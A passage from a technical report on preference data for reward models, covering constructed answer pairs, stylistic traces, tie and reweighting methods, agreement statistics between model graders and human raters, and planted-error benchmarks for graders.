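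Reviewers sent back 156 pairs, or 5.5%, because at least one answer was unsatisfactory. The faults were in 92 chosen answers and 71 rejected ones. Gemini rewrote these with the reviewers' criticism in its prompt, but 26 pairs still needed work, on 23 chosen answers and 5 rejected ones. A developer who checked only the rejected answers, which were deliberately bad, would have missed more than half of the faults.

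An answer can be unsatisfactory and still be ranked correctly, so the 5.5% isn't the rate of reversed labels. The figure may also be a poor guide to factual questions, where reviewers have no such list to check answers against.

### A false answer in the middle of the ranking

A ranking can be correct and still raise the reward of a false answer. In the constructed order of the penicillin example, B loses to A but beats C and D. If all four rewards start at 0, the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's reward down with a strength of 1 − σ(0), or one half.

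| Answer | Times chosen | Times rejected | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| B: one wrong date | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C: several errors | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| D: off the point | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |

The first training step therefore raises B, and none of the six labels records that B is false.

The table treats the rewards as four independent numbers, but a real reward model computes them from the text. If the model can't distinguish 1928 from 1938, it has to give A and B nearly the same reward. The upward and downward effects of the pair of A and B then cancel, while the four pairs that compare A or B with C or D raise both rewards, so the wrong answer ends up with about as much reward as the right one.

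More pairs of this kind can't solve the problem. If answer A had given 1929, all four answers would have been unacceptable, but the ranking, its six labels and the loss would have been the same. Because rewards have no fixed zero, the labels fit a model that scores every answer below some pass mark just as well as one that scores every answer above it.

An absolute correctness label would remove this freedom. Someone judges each answer on its own as correct or incorrect, and the developer adds a second term to the loss, with 0 as the pass mark:

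$$L_{\mathrm{correct}} = -\log \sigma(r), \qquad L_{\mathrm{incorrect}} = -\log \sigma(-r)$$

At the starting point, the label "incorrect" pushes B down by one half, which exactly cancels the upward push from the pairs. A reward model can satisfy both kinds of label by giving A a positive reward and the others negative rewards in the right order. The developer still has to decide whether D, which is true but doesn't answer the question, counts as correct.

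However, an absolute label is only as reliable as the fact-checking behind it. If a grader wrongly passes B, the new term pushes B up instead of down, and the net push doubles from 0.5 to 1.0.

Rankings of wrong answers can still be useful. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) removed every correct answer from their data and tested whether models could rank the rest. For most tasks, they had a rough measure of how wrong an answer was. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

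The orderings were right 55.3% of the time on average across the methods and models tested. The best result, 70.9%, came from having GPT-4o score the answers and keeping only the tenth of the pairs with the largest score gaps. GPT-4o did much worse on its own wrong answers than on those of weaker models.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. On shortest paths, accuracy rose from 14.2% to as much as 30.3%, slightly better than the best result from pairs of a right and a wrong answer. On a task of filling in missing names, pairs of wrong answers raised accuracy from 55.5% to at most 62.7%, while pairs with a right answer raised it to 80.5%. The test sets were small, with at most about 60 questions.

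Ranking B above C can be right, since a policy that moves from Pasteur to Fleming has improved. The danger is that a policy that always writes 1938 will never give the reward model a better answer to compare with B.

### Traces of how the worse answer was made

The chosen and rejected answers in a constructed pair often come from different models or prompts. If this leaves a recognisable trace in the text, a model can learn to detect the trace instead of the error. For example, every question in GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, code and science, offers a passage cut from a real document as the right answer, alongside plausible but wrong replacements written by a language model.

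GooseReason is meant for training a policy with a program that checks which letter the policy picked. This involves no reward model, but the policy could learn the same shortcut. To test whether the trace was detectable, Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, first trained classifiers on five measurements that ignore meaning, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. She scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random original option as more likely to be original than a random model-written one, where guessing gives 0.5.

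The better classifier scored 0.562 over 315,499 options, so the trace was detectable but faint. It scored 0.584 for mathematics, 0.583 for science and 0.416 for code. Xin read ten of the code questions and found that every wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as ">" instead of "<". She concludes that the options are too similar for surface measurements to tell apart.

That would explain a score near 0.5 but not one well below it. The lower score may have arisen because options from the same question ended up in both the training and test data. A right option would then closely resemble several wrong ones the classifier had already seen. The code score may therefore not indicate whether code has a trace.

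To find out whether a policy would use the trace, Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One learned from the original questions and the other from a version in which a model had rewritten every option, right and wrong. She tested both on three versions of 900 new questions.

| Training data | Original options | All options rewritten | Rewritten, with one original wrong option put back |
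|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Rewritten | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

Xin expected that a policy relying on the trace would lose more accuracy when an original wrong option was put back. The policy trained on the original questions lost 2.1 points and the one trained on the asymmetric data lost 2.7, so the asymmetric data did not measurably increase reliance on the trace.

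This is weak evidence that such traces are harmless. Guessing gives 25%, so neither policy had learned much in its 60 training steps, and Xin trained each only once. The test is also questionable because a model wrote the option that Xin put back, so a policy that had learned to avoid model-written text would have no obvious reason to pick it. The first two columns offer a more direct comparison. Rewriting all the options lowered the first policy's score by 7.1 points and the second's by 6.6, again a very small difference.

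Ma and colleagues checked Personalized RewardBench for similar traces in three ways:

- **Word overlap.** They used ROUGE-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen and rejected answers scored about 0.4 against each other. Chosen answers shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's list as rejected ones did, as one would expect if the pairs differ in content.
- **Style alone.** They trained one classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither picked out the chosen answers with more than 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.
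- **Paraphrasing.** They had another model rewrite every answer, and the accuracy of six existing reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models don't rely on stylistic shortcuts in this benchmark. The paraphrase test supports this for the six models, but none of them had trained on these pairs, so they could not have learned the trace from them. On the arts questions, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, higher than four of the six reward models. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the same recipe to make training data. The classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs, but a reward model trained on such data would have the same advantage.

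A much stronger trace appears when the two answers come from different models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO to refuse harmful requests. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones. In another, the policy wrote both and a reward model picked the best and worst. A linear classifier separated chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly in the GPT-4o dataset, but the two groups overlapped in the other.

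Models trained on the GPT-4o set were much less safe than models trained on their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a seriously harmful reply to 56% of the test attacks after training on the GPT-4o set, compared with 16% after training on its own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66% and 29%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed.

Wang and colleagues believe that the policies learned superficial differences between the two writers. They tried to identify these differences using a related dataset in which people selected the chosen answers. The attack success rate was 51% before any changes, 49% with the answers' lengths matched, 60% with their formatting cleaned up, and 53% with their relevance matched. A developer who removes the obvious differences may therefore leave the important ones in place.

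But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the trace. Nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was safer than the policy's own in each pair, whereas the reward model ranked the self-written answers for safety. Some of the damage may have come from pairs that ranked the less safe answer higher.

### Pairs that are too easy

The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps, and after that the pairs had almost no effect on the reward model. A pair's effect on training is scaled by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. This factor falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If a reward model can reach a gap of 5 by recognising clumsy prose, further training on that pair will do little to make it detect the factual error in the same answer.

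Answer pairs that are harder to tell apart don't always make better training data. In *More is Less*, the safest policies came from data in which the classifier could separate the better answers from the worse ones moderately well. Where it could hardly separate them, the preference may have been too weak or inconsistent to learn from.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors a policy makes naturally. The experiment supports using pairs that a policy writes itself, but it tested harmful replies, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained on planted date errors would detect natural ones.

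The most direct remedy is to change only one quality at a time. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built a method called Crome on this idea at Google DeepMind:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, with as few other changes as possible.
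3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. They train a reward model on the original data alone, and keep only those new pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The tied pairs are there to remove shortcuts. If the question is how to prune a rose, answers A and C are equally useless, and a reward model that still prefers one of them must be responding to something irrelevant. With Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

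$$L_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is smallest when the rewards are equal. This lets the researchers train against length, formatting and other shortcuts without having to list them.

The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for scoring reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, with UltraFeedback as the original data. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

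| Training data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 79.14 | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 |
| RRM | 83.46 | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 |
| Crome | 85.46 | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 |

Crome clearly improves on the original data. Its lead over RRM comes entirely from safety, because its losses on the two chat categories outweigh its gain on reasoning.

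Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that reads both answers together outperformed the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy still fell 19.8% from its level on the unaltered benchmark, while RRM's fell 21.5%.

The filter in step 4 makes the data harder, but it can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new pairs have the wrong order, and that the first reward model ranks the better answer higher 80% of the time. Its ranking contradicts the label on 190 of the 950 correct pairs and on 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If the developer keeps only these 230 pairs, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 17%. Crome includes a verification step before the filter, and the filter is safe only if that step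 works well.

It's also hard to make an answer worse in only one way. The rejected answers in Personalized RewardBench were supposed to differ from the chosen ones only in their fit to the user, but reviewers also scored them lower on factuality. On arts questions, the rejected answers scored 4.55 and the chosen ones 4.94, with smaller gaps in the other two areas.

### Rewriting the style and reweighting the pairs

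Paraphrasing both answers can remove a trace if the paraphrase keeps the error. For code, Xin had the model change only names, comments and formatting, because a free paraphrase might repair the planted bug. A paraphraser could likewise correct the year in answer B. If a developer then labelled B and its corrected paraphrase as a tie, the label would train the reward model to ignore whether the year is right.

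Srivastava and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring unrelated questions, which require no rewriting. They also tried tied pairs made by paraphrasing, and others in which a model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the worse answer's style. All of these did better than the one-quality edits without ties. The unrelated questions scored highest on RewardBench, and the answers with matched content scored highest on reWordBench.

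DynaCF, a method from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, uses rewritten answers to test the reward model instead of training on them. Fixed rules strip formatting, repetition or a confident tone from the chosen answer. During training, the method measures how far each change moves the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and gives the pair a weight of

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

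where s is the average movement plus a penalty if the preference flips. If removing bullet points cuts a lead from 2.0 to 1.4, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4 of its normal weight. For mathematics and code, the rules must preserve every number. They don't require this for ordinary questions, so a shortened answer about penicillin could lose its date.

When Liu and colleagues also trained on the rewritten pairs, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4, and to 73.8 when they gave these pairs more weight. Unlike Crome's ties, these pairs kept the original preference, with a rewritten version of the chosen answer preferred to the same rejected answer.

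Another option is to derive the weights from a benchmark. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does. They chose weights that should reduce errors on the hard comparisons while increasing them on the easy ones, and retrained the model.

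| Method | Reward model | Hard, before | Hard, after | Easy, before | Easy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 50.0 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 54.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Patterning, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | 42.4 | 52.6 | 87.6 | 82.0 |

Guessing scores 50% on these comparisons, so when the wrong answer had the more appealing style, DynaCF moved the smaller model from favouring that answer to doing no better than chance. Making a reward model less sensitive to style doesn't give it the knowledge to recognise a false date. DynaCF's training data came from human annotators, so its gains may not carry over to constructed rankings.

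Patterning mostly improved one kind of accuracy while reducing another. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 0.4 points with three targets and rose by 1.7 with fifteen. On RewardBench 2, which played no part in setting the weights, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

After the three-target version did badly on safety questions that a model should answer, Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace much of the drop to a small class of training pairs. They confirmed the cause with an ablation.

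## Agreement between model grades and human judgement

Developers usually test a grader's labels by comparing them with labels from people. In a typical agreement study, people and the grader judge the same answers under the same instructions, without seeing each other's verdicts, and researchers count how often the labels match. A good study has at least two people judge each answer, because a grader can hardly be expected to match people more often than they match each other.

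A study that compares model grades with human judgements can show that a grader could stand in for a human rater on the kind of answer tested, but most of these studies ask raters for a judgement without having them check the facts.

### Raw agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one label is very common. Suppose a person and a model grader each judge 100 answers, each marks 80 as acceptable, and they give the same label to 80. Their raw agreement is 80%, but if they had assigned their labels independently at those rates, they would still be expected to agree on 68 answers.

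| | Grader: acceptable | Grader: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Person: acceptable | 70 | 10 |
| Person: unacceptable | 10 | 10 |

If both had handed out their labels at random, still marking 80% as acceptable, they would have agreed on "acceptable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on "unacceptable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

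$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A grader that marked all 100 answers acceptable would also agree with the person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a reward model. The person rejected 20 answers and the grader accepted 10 of them, so if the person was right, the grader passed half of the bad answers.

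Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If both raters had accepted only half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. This makes it hard to compare kappas from datasets with very different shares of good answers.

For grades on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

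Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version, for n answers without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. In the penicillin example, the careful grader's order was A, B, D, C and the constructed order was A, B, C, D. Two answers differ by one rank each, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

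If a grader gave every answer two extra points, the new grades would have a perfect rank correlation with the original ones. The extra points would do no harm if the developer turned the grades into pairs, because only the order counts, but they would create false passes if the developer accepted every answer above a pass mark.

### The claim that graders match people as well as people do

This claim goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with follow-ups, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. These are the results for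 the opening questions:

| Raters compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when ties were counted and 85% when they were left out, while people agreed with each other 67% and 82% of the time. The claim therefore holds for this test, but the 85% usually quoted covers only part of the data. On the opening questions, leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. If a grader overlooks the wrong date in answer B and calls A and B equally good, the 85% figure doesn't count that mistake.

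Many of the remaining comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. In reward model training, the answers to a prompt often come from the same policy, so 70% is probably the better guide.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that each vote combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single verdict. Two raters may agree that an answer is better because it is clearer, without either noticing that it contains a false statement.

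### Newer graders on the same test

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. Raw agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only between 0.38 and 0.51. For every grader, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only about half of it. Their raw figures exclude comparisons that the human rater called a tie, while their kappas apparently include them. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement is one third, as they say, that kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of 67% with ties counted. Ties would then account for about 17 points of the gap and chance for 16. Either way, the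 84.9% figure makes the grader look much more reliable than it is.

The average gap between raw agreement and kappa was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled by objective correctness, and about 10 points on RewardBench. Much of this difference comes from the graders' higher accuracy on RewardBench. When a benchmark has two equally common labels and no ties, kappa is (2 × raw agreement) − 1, so the gap equals the error rate.

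The ranking of the graders also changed with the benchmark. The table gives kappas for six of the 21.

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |

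Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because all 21 graders had kappas so similar on MT-Bench that a small difference could move a grader several places.

Among the three OpenAI models, kappa on JudgeBench nearly doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but kappa on MT-Bench hardly changed. A grader can evidently become much better at recognising correct answers without agreeing noticeably more with people. MT-Bench kappa changed so little partly because the human raters often disagreed with each other, which left little room for improvement. A developer who chose a grader by its MT-Bench score would see almost no reason to prefer GPT-5.4 to GPT-4o.

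These kappas may understate what the newer models can do, because the researchers switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many of these models normally do before answering.

### Medical answers

Medicine is a useful test because the raters are experts and many of the errors are factual. In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses GPT-4.1 to grade responses to 5,000 realistic medical scenarios against about 48,000 grading criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

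*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed the physicians' labels to measure how well they agreed with each other. The data contain 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion, such as whether it sought missing context. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and gave conflicting labels in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two raters, so these figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.37, almost the same as in the worked example.

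OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. For each label, F1 combines how often the grader was right when it used the label with the share of cases deserving the label that it found. Macro F1 is the average over the two labels, "met" and "not met". The grader in the worked example has an F1 of 0.875 for acceptable answers and 0.5 for unacceptable ones, or 0.69 on average. A grader with a macro F1 of about 0.7 could therefore pass half of the answers a physician would fail, although other mixtures of errors give the same average.

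Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would barely raise agreement, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case.

Missing information or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree. Disagreement did not increase on questions where medicine has no settled answer. Developers could therefore improve both human and model labels somewhat by writing clearer questions, but missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

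A study from Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine), gives a less favourable picture of the graders themselves. The questions came from community health workers, and language models and local clinicians answered them in English and Kinyarwanda. Six other Rwandan clinicians evaluated 524 query-response pairs, each with up to six answers, or about 3,000 answers in all. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, omissions and the risk of harm.

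Two clinicians scored each answer independently, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. Five language-model graders scored the same answers from the same written criteria and four examples. The average quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.53 between two graders, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a grader and a clinician.

The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. Williams and colleagues counted a match when there was at least a 95% probability that the grader's expected average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. This is fairly weak agreement, because two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every answer. If a clinician gives two answers a 5 and a 3 and the grader gives them a 3 and a 5, the averages match, but the grader's label for the pair would reverse the clinician's ranking.

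Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight. The best weighted combination of graders matched the clinicians on five. Combining graders can offset one grader's leniency with another's harshness, but it can't correct an error they all make. Nearly every grader gave nearly every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians found bias in some, so a reward model would learn almost nothing from labels on that criterion.

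Williams and colleagues suggest that the grading criteria may explain why HealthBench looked so much better than the Rwandan study. HealthBench graders check whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as naming a dose, while graders in the Rwandan study scored broad qualities such as "understanding of local context". The studies also defined success differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the criteria matter.

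Two other medical studies support this explanation. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and the grader sorted patients' questions about surgery using the same four categories. They agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Chance agreement was therefore only about 53%, so one very common label does not explain the high raw agreement.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports similarly strong results for summaries of medical records. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the summaries using an established scoring scheme, and its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human scores. This measure reaches 1 when raters give identical scores. Grading a summary may be easier than grading an answer from memory, because the grader can compare the summary with the record.

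### Student essays

Essays are harder to grade because their quality depends on many things. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), from a project led at the University of Cambridge, compared AI marks with official marks for 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. The team tried 27 combinations of instructions for each of three graders: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It used a fifth of the essays to choose the best combinations, then averaged the three graders' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate graders.

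| University | Same degree class | Average difference, out of 100 | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The average difference is the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but the other measures are clearly worse at Nottingham. If most essays receive similar marks, a grader can come close to the official mark every time without distinguishing better essays from worse ones.

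The AI graders' marks also bunched in the middle. On average, they gave several points less to an essay that a human had marked 75, and several points more to one that a human had marked 50. The spread of the AI marks was between 47% and 82% of the human spread, depending on the grader and university. Telling the graders how marks are usually distributed and warning them against bunching did not remove it.

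OpRaise treats the bunching as a bias in the graders, but some of it would appear even with a perfect grader, because human marks involve luck. Some essays with very high marks will have had a generous marker, and a perfect grader would mark those lower. The comparison used one official mark per essay, so it can't separate this effect from a true bias.

The Spearman correlations show that the graders often ordered the essays differently from the human markers, so some pairs made from the grades would be incorrect. Bunching alone would not cause these errors, because it leaves the order of the essays unchanged. It causes a separate problem when developers keep only pairs with a large difference in grades, as Shen and colleagues did with UltraFeedback, because fewer pairs pass the threshold.

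The model graders agreed with each other much more closely than with people, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair. The models also gave more credit than human markers did for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Shared preferences like these can make models agree closely without making their marks more accurate, so a second model is a poor substitute for an independent check.

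### Errors in human labels

The comparisons so far treat the human label as the standard, although people often disagree with each other. If a question has a right answer, at least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong. Besides the 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 66% on AlpacaFarm, another set of human preferences.

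Feng and colleagues also tested whether human verdicts stayed consistent when the order of the two answers was swapped. On a difficult set, in which one model had written all six answers to each question, the verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of pairs. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because in a related test on these questions, graduate-level researchers spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each difficult comparison.

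Disagreement reveals only some of the errors, because two people can overlook the same one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. When they ran it on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless", it found hundreds of errors. Most of these tasks did not involve code.

A count of hundreds doesn't show how often the "flawless" rating was wrong overall. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This suggests that showing raters possible errors and letting them check each one could improve human labels before they are used to judge a grader.

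Showing people a model's judgement risks persuading them of a wrong answer. In the MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from theirs. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have pointed out real mistakes or just been persuasive. We can't tell which from the votes alone, because nobody established the right answer independently.

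### When the person and the grader are both wrong

Errors in the human labels can make a good grader look worse than a bad one. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error, as answer B does. A person accepts all 80 correct answers but notices only 10 of the 20 errors. The next table compares this person with three graders that also accept every correct answer.

| Grader | False passes | Raw agreement with the person | Kappa |
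|---|---|---|---|
| Notices all 20 errors | 0 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Misses 10 errors, 5 of which the person also missed | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Misses the same 10 errors as the person | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

Raw agreement can't distinguish a perfect grader from one that misses half of the errors. Kappa can, but both measures score a grader highest when it repeats the human judge's mistakes.

The last row is an extreme case, but people and language models probably overlook many of the same errors, such as a plausible but wrong date. Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility for their own results, that a grader disagrees with clinicians because the grader is closer to the truth. Researchers can't test either possibility by collecting more opinions of the same kind. They have to know which answers are wrong, either by planting the errors or by using questions with verified answers.

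## Whether graders notice planted errors

Researchers test a grader by planting an error in a good answer and checking whether the grade falls. For the penicillin question, they would change 1928 to 1938 in answer A.

In this test, the researchers know which answer is wrong because they planted the error, so the results don't depend on human raters being right, as they do in an agreement study. The researchers can count false passes directly and check whether a grader catches bad calculations but misses bad dates.

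The edits have to be real errors, or a grader that correctly accepts the edited text will be counted as missing one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a strict design for mathematics, in which a program makes every edit. The program shifts a number by one or two, swaps two digits or changes a single digit, and it corrupts the reasoning and the final answer in separate copies. Simple rules like these don't work as well for ordinary prose, so researchers often have a language model write the errors.

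A fair test also includes answers without errors, because a grader that criticised everything would catch every planted mistake. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning and compared three graders. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. o4-mini was better than DeepSeek-V3.1 once false alarms were taken into account.

### The FBI benchmark

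*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its answers in 22 ways. Graduate students checked the results and accepted a change as an error only if it deserved a lower score. Of the benchmark's 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain real errors and 516 contain harmless changes such as paraphrases.

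The team tested five models as graders, in three formats:

- **Single answer.** The grader scores the original and the altered answer separately. It misses the error if the score doesn't fall.
- **Pair.** The grader sees both answers, once in each order. It misses the error unless it prefers the original both times.
- **With a reference answer.** The grader scores the altered answer and sees the original as a model answer. It misses the error if it gives a perfect score.

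On average, the graders missed more than half of the errors. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo missed them. For single answers and pairs, the results come from the prompts that worked best on factual errors.

| Planted error | Single answer | Pair | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Name replaced | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Fact reversed | 46% | 27% | 0% |
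| Important fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| All factual errors | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| All reasoning errors | 25% | 32% | 4% |
| All failures to follow instructions | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| All writing errors | 57% | 64% | 26% |

GPT-4-Turbo did better on reasoning errors than on factual ones, probably because a grader can redo a calculation but can check a date only against what it learned in training. Other models did worse on factual errors in single answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of them and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%. Graders had trouble noticing removed facts even with a reference answer, perhaps because the remaining text contains no errors.

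The last column makes the reference format look better than it is. GPT-4-Turbo gave a 10 to only 6 of the 74 answers with a changed number, but it gave 8 or more to 42 of them. A developer who accepted scores of 8 or more would therefore pass 57% of these wrong answers, compared with 8% if they accepted only 10s.

In the single-answer format, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score after 46% of factual errors but also after 29% of harmless changes, so some of its detections were probably due to chance. For pairs, the figures were 58% and 28%. With a reference answer, 89% of the answers with factual errors and 37% of the harmless rewrites fell short of a perfect score. The gap between the two rates was still largest with the reference, although the harmless changes covered all kinds of prompts, not only factual ones.

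When given a reference answer, Llama-3-70B gave a perfect score to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but it also gave one to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. The 1% figure alone therefore overstates how well it notices errors.

More detailed instructions didn't help graders notice errors in single answers. When GPT-4-Turbo graded one named quality using written criteria, it missed 76% of factual errors instead of 54%. It also changed its score after only 3% of harmless changes, far less often than with the simpler prompt. The detailed prompt used a scale of only 1 to 3, so a small error could easily leave the score unchanged. A scale of 1 to 5 improved detection slightly.

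Developers can use planted errors to repair grading criteria. In *Mubric* (2026), a language model writes the criteria for a task, then grades a good answer and several deliberately damaged ones. If a damaged answer doesn't score far enough below the good one, the method revises the criteria and tests them again.

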